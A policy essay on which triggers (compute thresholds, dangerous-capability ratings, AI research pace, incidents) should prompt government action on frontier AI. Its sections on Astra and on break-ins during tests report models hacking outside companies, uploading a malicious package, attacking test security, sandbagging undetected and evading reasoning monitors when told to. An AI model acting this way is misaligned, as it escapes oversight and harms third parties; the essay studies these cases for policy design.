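Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the main risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California set a threshold of 10^26 operations in a 2025 law. Developers above it must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. Neither law requires defense or intelligence action, but a drafter could use the same thresholds to trigger it.

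A common rule of thumb gives the count:

operations = 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training data

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads. Training a model that uses 300 billion weights on each of 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below California's. The developer can calculate this total before training begins, so a compute threshold gives more notice than any test of a finished model.

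Training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts operations the way California does, those models are not "frontier models" under California law.

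Kaplan thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029. The 2029 figure is below both legal thresholds, so the laws would stop covering models with that ability as more developers became able to afford to train them.

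Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders estimate computation poorly even for an American company. For a foreign laboratory, they can do little more than estimate the most computation its hardware could perform, which does not establish whether the laboratory has crossed a threshold. If the Huawei site in Horinger ran its chips at 40 percent of their rated speed, it could reach a threshold of 10^26 operations in about five weeks and one of 10^25 in less than four days.

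A company can also aim just below a compute threshold, as bomb designers could with a 150-kiloton limit. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below its threshold, but it then has to judge the model on other grounds. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It is a sensible way to choose which developers an agency should question first, but it would be a weak reason to take custody of a developer's model weights.

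### OpenAI's "Critical" line for hacking

A capability threshold is a line defined by one dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has such lines for biological and chemical weapons, for cybersecurity and for AI that improves AI, each at a "High" and a "Critical" level. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, at every level of severity and without human help.
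- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

A model rated High needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This is a complete trigger, with a condition, an action and a named body, and it took effect in 2026.

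OpenAI gave the first warning on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, it had concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, which was still in development. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence OpenAI gathered next. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

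Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that let it run commands on the computer itself once the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to full control. On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

This is much better evidence than anyone has offered for an AGI claim, because each attack either works or doesn't. Still, the first condition requires "many" hardened systems, and the expert tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI judged that this was enough, but a more reluctant evaluator could have asked for tests on the systems of a bank and a power station too.

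### What the finding set off

The action was less clear than the condition. On August 7, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It had also stopped some frontier training for two weeks, but attributed that pause to the hacking incident it disclosed in July, when other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company restarted a large run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3, four weeks after the first warning.

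OpenAI had also promised in the framework to update it before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it in mid-August. OpenAI's decisions are defensible because it added safeguards before release, but a government that copied "halt further development" into a statute would want to specify what has to stop and who may restart it.

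The finding did change who could use the model. OpenAI first gave its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and blocked those abilities in the versions for other customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also stop some legitimate defensive work. In OpenAI's own test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

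Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and other models had already broken into Hugging Face by then, so a trigger set at that rating would have given no warning of the break-in. The ARC-AGI tests gave no warning either, and it would be unfair to hold that against them but not against a capability threshold. A drafter could set the trigger at the High level instead, which several earlier models had reached, but it would go off more often.

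OpenAI also judged its own model, using its own threshold and scale. Michael Dukakis Institute commentary on Astra points this out, though it praises the company for disclosing facts against its own interest. The people who do the assessing can also change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

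A model might also distort its own results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on purpose without detection in tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. Astra did this under instruction, and in other tests it broke safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, a threshold based on a model's best performance is only as reliable as the testers' ability to elicit that performance.

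A government could move the decision outside the company and replace "many" with a number. A hypothetical clause might read:

> If the testing agency finds that a model, with the best available tools and no human help, can take control of at least three of ten well-defended systems, the developer shall protect the model's weights to a military standard within 30 days. The agency shall keep the list of systems secret and replace it every six months.

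The threshold of three out of ten is arbitrary, but two honest officials would agree on the count. The clause also gives a reason for this action, since a foreign service that stole the weights could use them to break into such systems.

### The government's review and NSPM-11

The US government has no rule like that. It reviews new models before release if their developers agree, and it reviewed Astra this way. No score or number of operations compels a company to submit a model. As Constantin notes, the arrangement expressly disclaims "preclearance", so a company doesn't need the government's approval and doesn't get it by taking part.

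In Astra's case, OpenAI's own threshold helped bring about a government review. On August 7, the company responded to its cyber findings by promising steps that included testing by government agencies. This is a decent result, but it depends on the company following its own rule.

President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026. The part that Basumallik and colleagues discuss gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to update their buying procedures for the "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models" from several vendors. These requirements depend on the date and on how a model ranks against its rivals, not on whether it is AGI or has a dangerous ability.

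The phrase "most advanced" works well in a procurement order. Astra came out a month before the deadline, and officials did not need a new memorandum to consider it. The phrase would be useless as a warning, because some model is always the most advanced. The memorandum also shows that a capability does little to determine the response. OpenAI restricted Astra because of its hacking skill, but that same skill is a reason for an intelligence agency to want it quickly.

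The agencies may buy AI systems before they have settled how to assess them. Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish its assessment framework and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how, or whether, the Pentagon would coordinate that work with the faster review under NSPM-11.

### The speed of AI research

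If AI makes AI research much faster, every other dangerous ability may arrive sooner than planners expect. OpenAI's framework therefore has a Critical level for self-improvement. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated, which the company has discussed in terms of a factor of two. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. The central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low,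 but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

Readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably have imagined a figure lower than 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

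METR then made its own estimate, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it let METR use Anthropic's models for free.

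The main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
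| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

If the threshold is two, the main analysis's estimate falls just below it, and the confidence interval includes values on both sides. The 150-kiloton test had the same problem. The lower figure for all developers might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

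The wording of the threshold also matters. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress rose from 1 unit a month to 2, AI would supply 0.8 of the extra unit, and the pace without it would be 1.2. This would meet a threshold of "progress has doubled" but not "AI has doubled progress", because AI would have multiplied the pace by only 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7.

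Outsiders can do little to check any of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly says of the index that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, but that the internal models make this hard to defend.

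METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. It also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the argument. Anthropic's reason justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but it is a weak reason to keep it from officials with security clearances. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

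On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. The threshold is met if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written that, on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company had met the threshold.

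A threshold that counts expectations can trigger action early, which is its main attraction for a government. But the trigger then depends on a forecast by the company with the most to lose or gain. The reasoning behind such forecasts also varies in quality. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions.

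By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. Yet by the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

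Kavukcuoglu may have had new results, or he may have meant only that AI now helps to build its successors, which can be true while the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic and Google DeepMind may also be in different positions. An official applying a single national trigger for "accelerated AI research" would have to work out which explanation was right, using indexes that each company built for itself.

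An agency would have no index of research pace for a rival's laboratory. At home, the pace of research is probably best used to decide how often to run other checks. If the pace doubles, a six-monthly assessment of dangerous abilities covers what used to be a year of progress, so an agency could test every three months instead. Testing more often follows directly from the finding and does little harm if the finding is wrong.

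### Break-ins during tests

Accidents give officials a definite event to respond to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

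Meta confirmed a similar case, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express covered another at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

If a law had required developers to tell a national agency within 72 hours when their model entered an outside system without permission, officials would not have had to decide whether the model was AGI, Critical or even very capable. The victim could also have reported the break-in, so the agency would not have relied entirely on the developer. The agency would have learned from cases at four companies in one summer that the problem was how the industry ran its tests, not one careless laboratory.

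Existing incident rules can be narrow. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of model weights or loss of control of a model if either leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody and involves no such deception seems to fall outside the definition, although an intelligence agency would most want to hear about this kind of near miss.

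An incident trigger takes effect only after someone has suffered a break-in, but it can still prompt action before the next one. OpenAI turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a trap to test whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

The facts of an incident are also easier to agree on than its meaning. Anthropic's four cases could show that its models were dangerously capable, that they were reckless, or that someone had set up a network badly. If a foreign military's model escaped, that country's government might deny that any model was involved, and the victims might be unable to tell the model from a human hacker. RAND's players had this trouble with a cyberattack of unknown origin.

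Developers would also adjust to the rule. A company that tests its models hard will have more accidents than one that barely tests them, and a company that expects punishment will look less closely at its logs. American aviation partly addresses this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, after which regulators usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation. An incident rule for AI would need a similar protection, which is easier to offer if the trigger leads to an investigation rather than a seizure.

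### What a list of dangers can miss

None of the four passes every test, though they fail in different places.

| Test | Compute | Dangerous ability | Pace of AI research | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | By the developer; roughly, at best, by others | With access to the model | Only inside the company | Often, if developer or victim reports |
| Agreed | Mostly | Partly; "many" and "hardened" need numbers | No | On the facts, less on the cause |
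| Early enough | Yes | Usually, but not for Hugging Face | Yes, if forecasts count | Only for the next case |
| Tied to a specific danger or action | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Hard to game | No | Partly | Doubtful | Partly |
| Decided by a named body | Yes, in the EU | Yes, but usually the developer | Yes, but the developer | Only if a law names one |

The organization that sets a threshold can also change it. OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped persuasion from its tracked abilities and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lesser category for further research. OpenAI thought that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that nobody could study nuclear weapons properly without classified information. A defense ministry might reach the opposite conclusion on both, and Representative Harrigan's list includes them. Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival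 releases a comparable model without them, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, keeps its own protections stronger than the rival's and judges that overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

A list can leave out a danger because nobody thought of it, which is harder to fix. When Astra arrived, the ability to undermine safeguards was only in OpenAI's research category. Yet Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and it could sometimes evade those monitors when told to. That skill weakens the checks on every ability on the list, even though it kills nobody by itself.

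Taking the idea of AGI seriously prompts an agency to look for abilities that its list of triggers omits. A system with broad abilities is more likely to have some that no drafter listed, and it can combine them in ways that separate tests don't cover. An agency that tracks only hacking, pathogens and research speed may pass a model on all three without asking what else it can do.

A drafter can preserve that question without using the term "AGI". OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A statute could require the testing agency to report any ability, listed or not, that could plausibly cause harm on that scale. "Plausibly" would be as open to dispute as "most cognitive tasks", so the clause could support a briefing or further tests but not an attack. Officials would at least be arguing about the harm rather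 than about whether the machine was intelligent.
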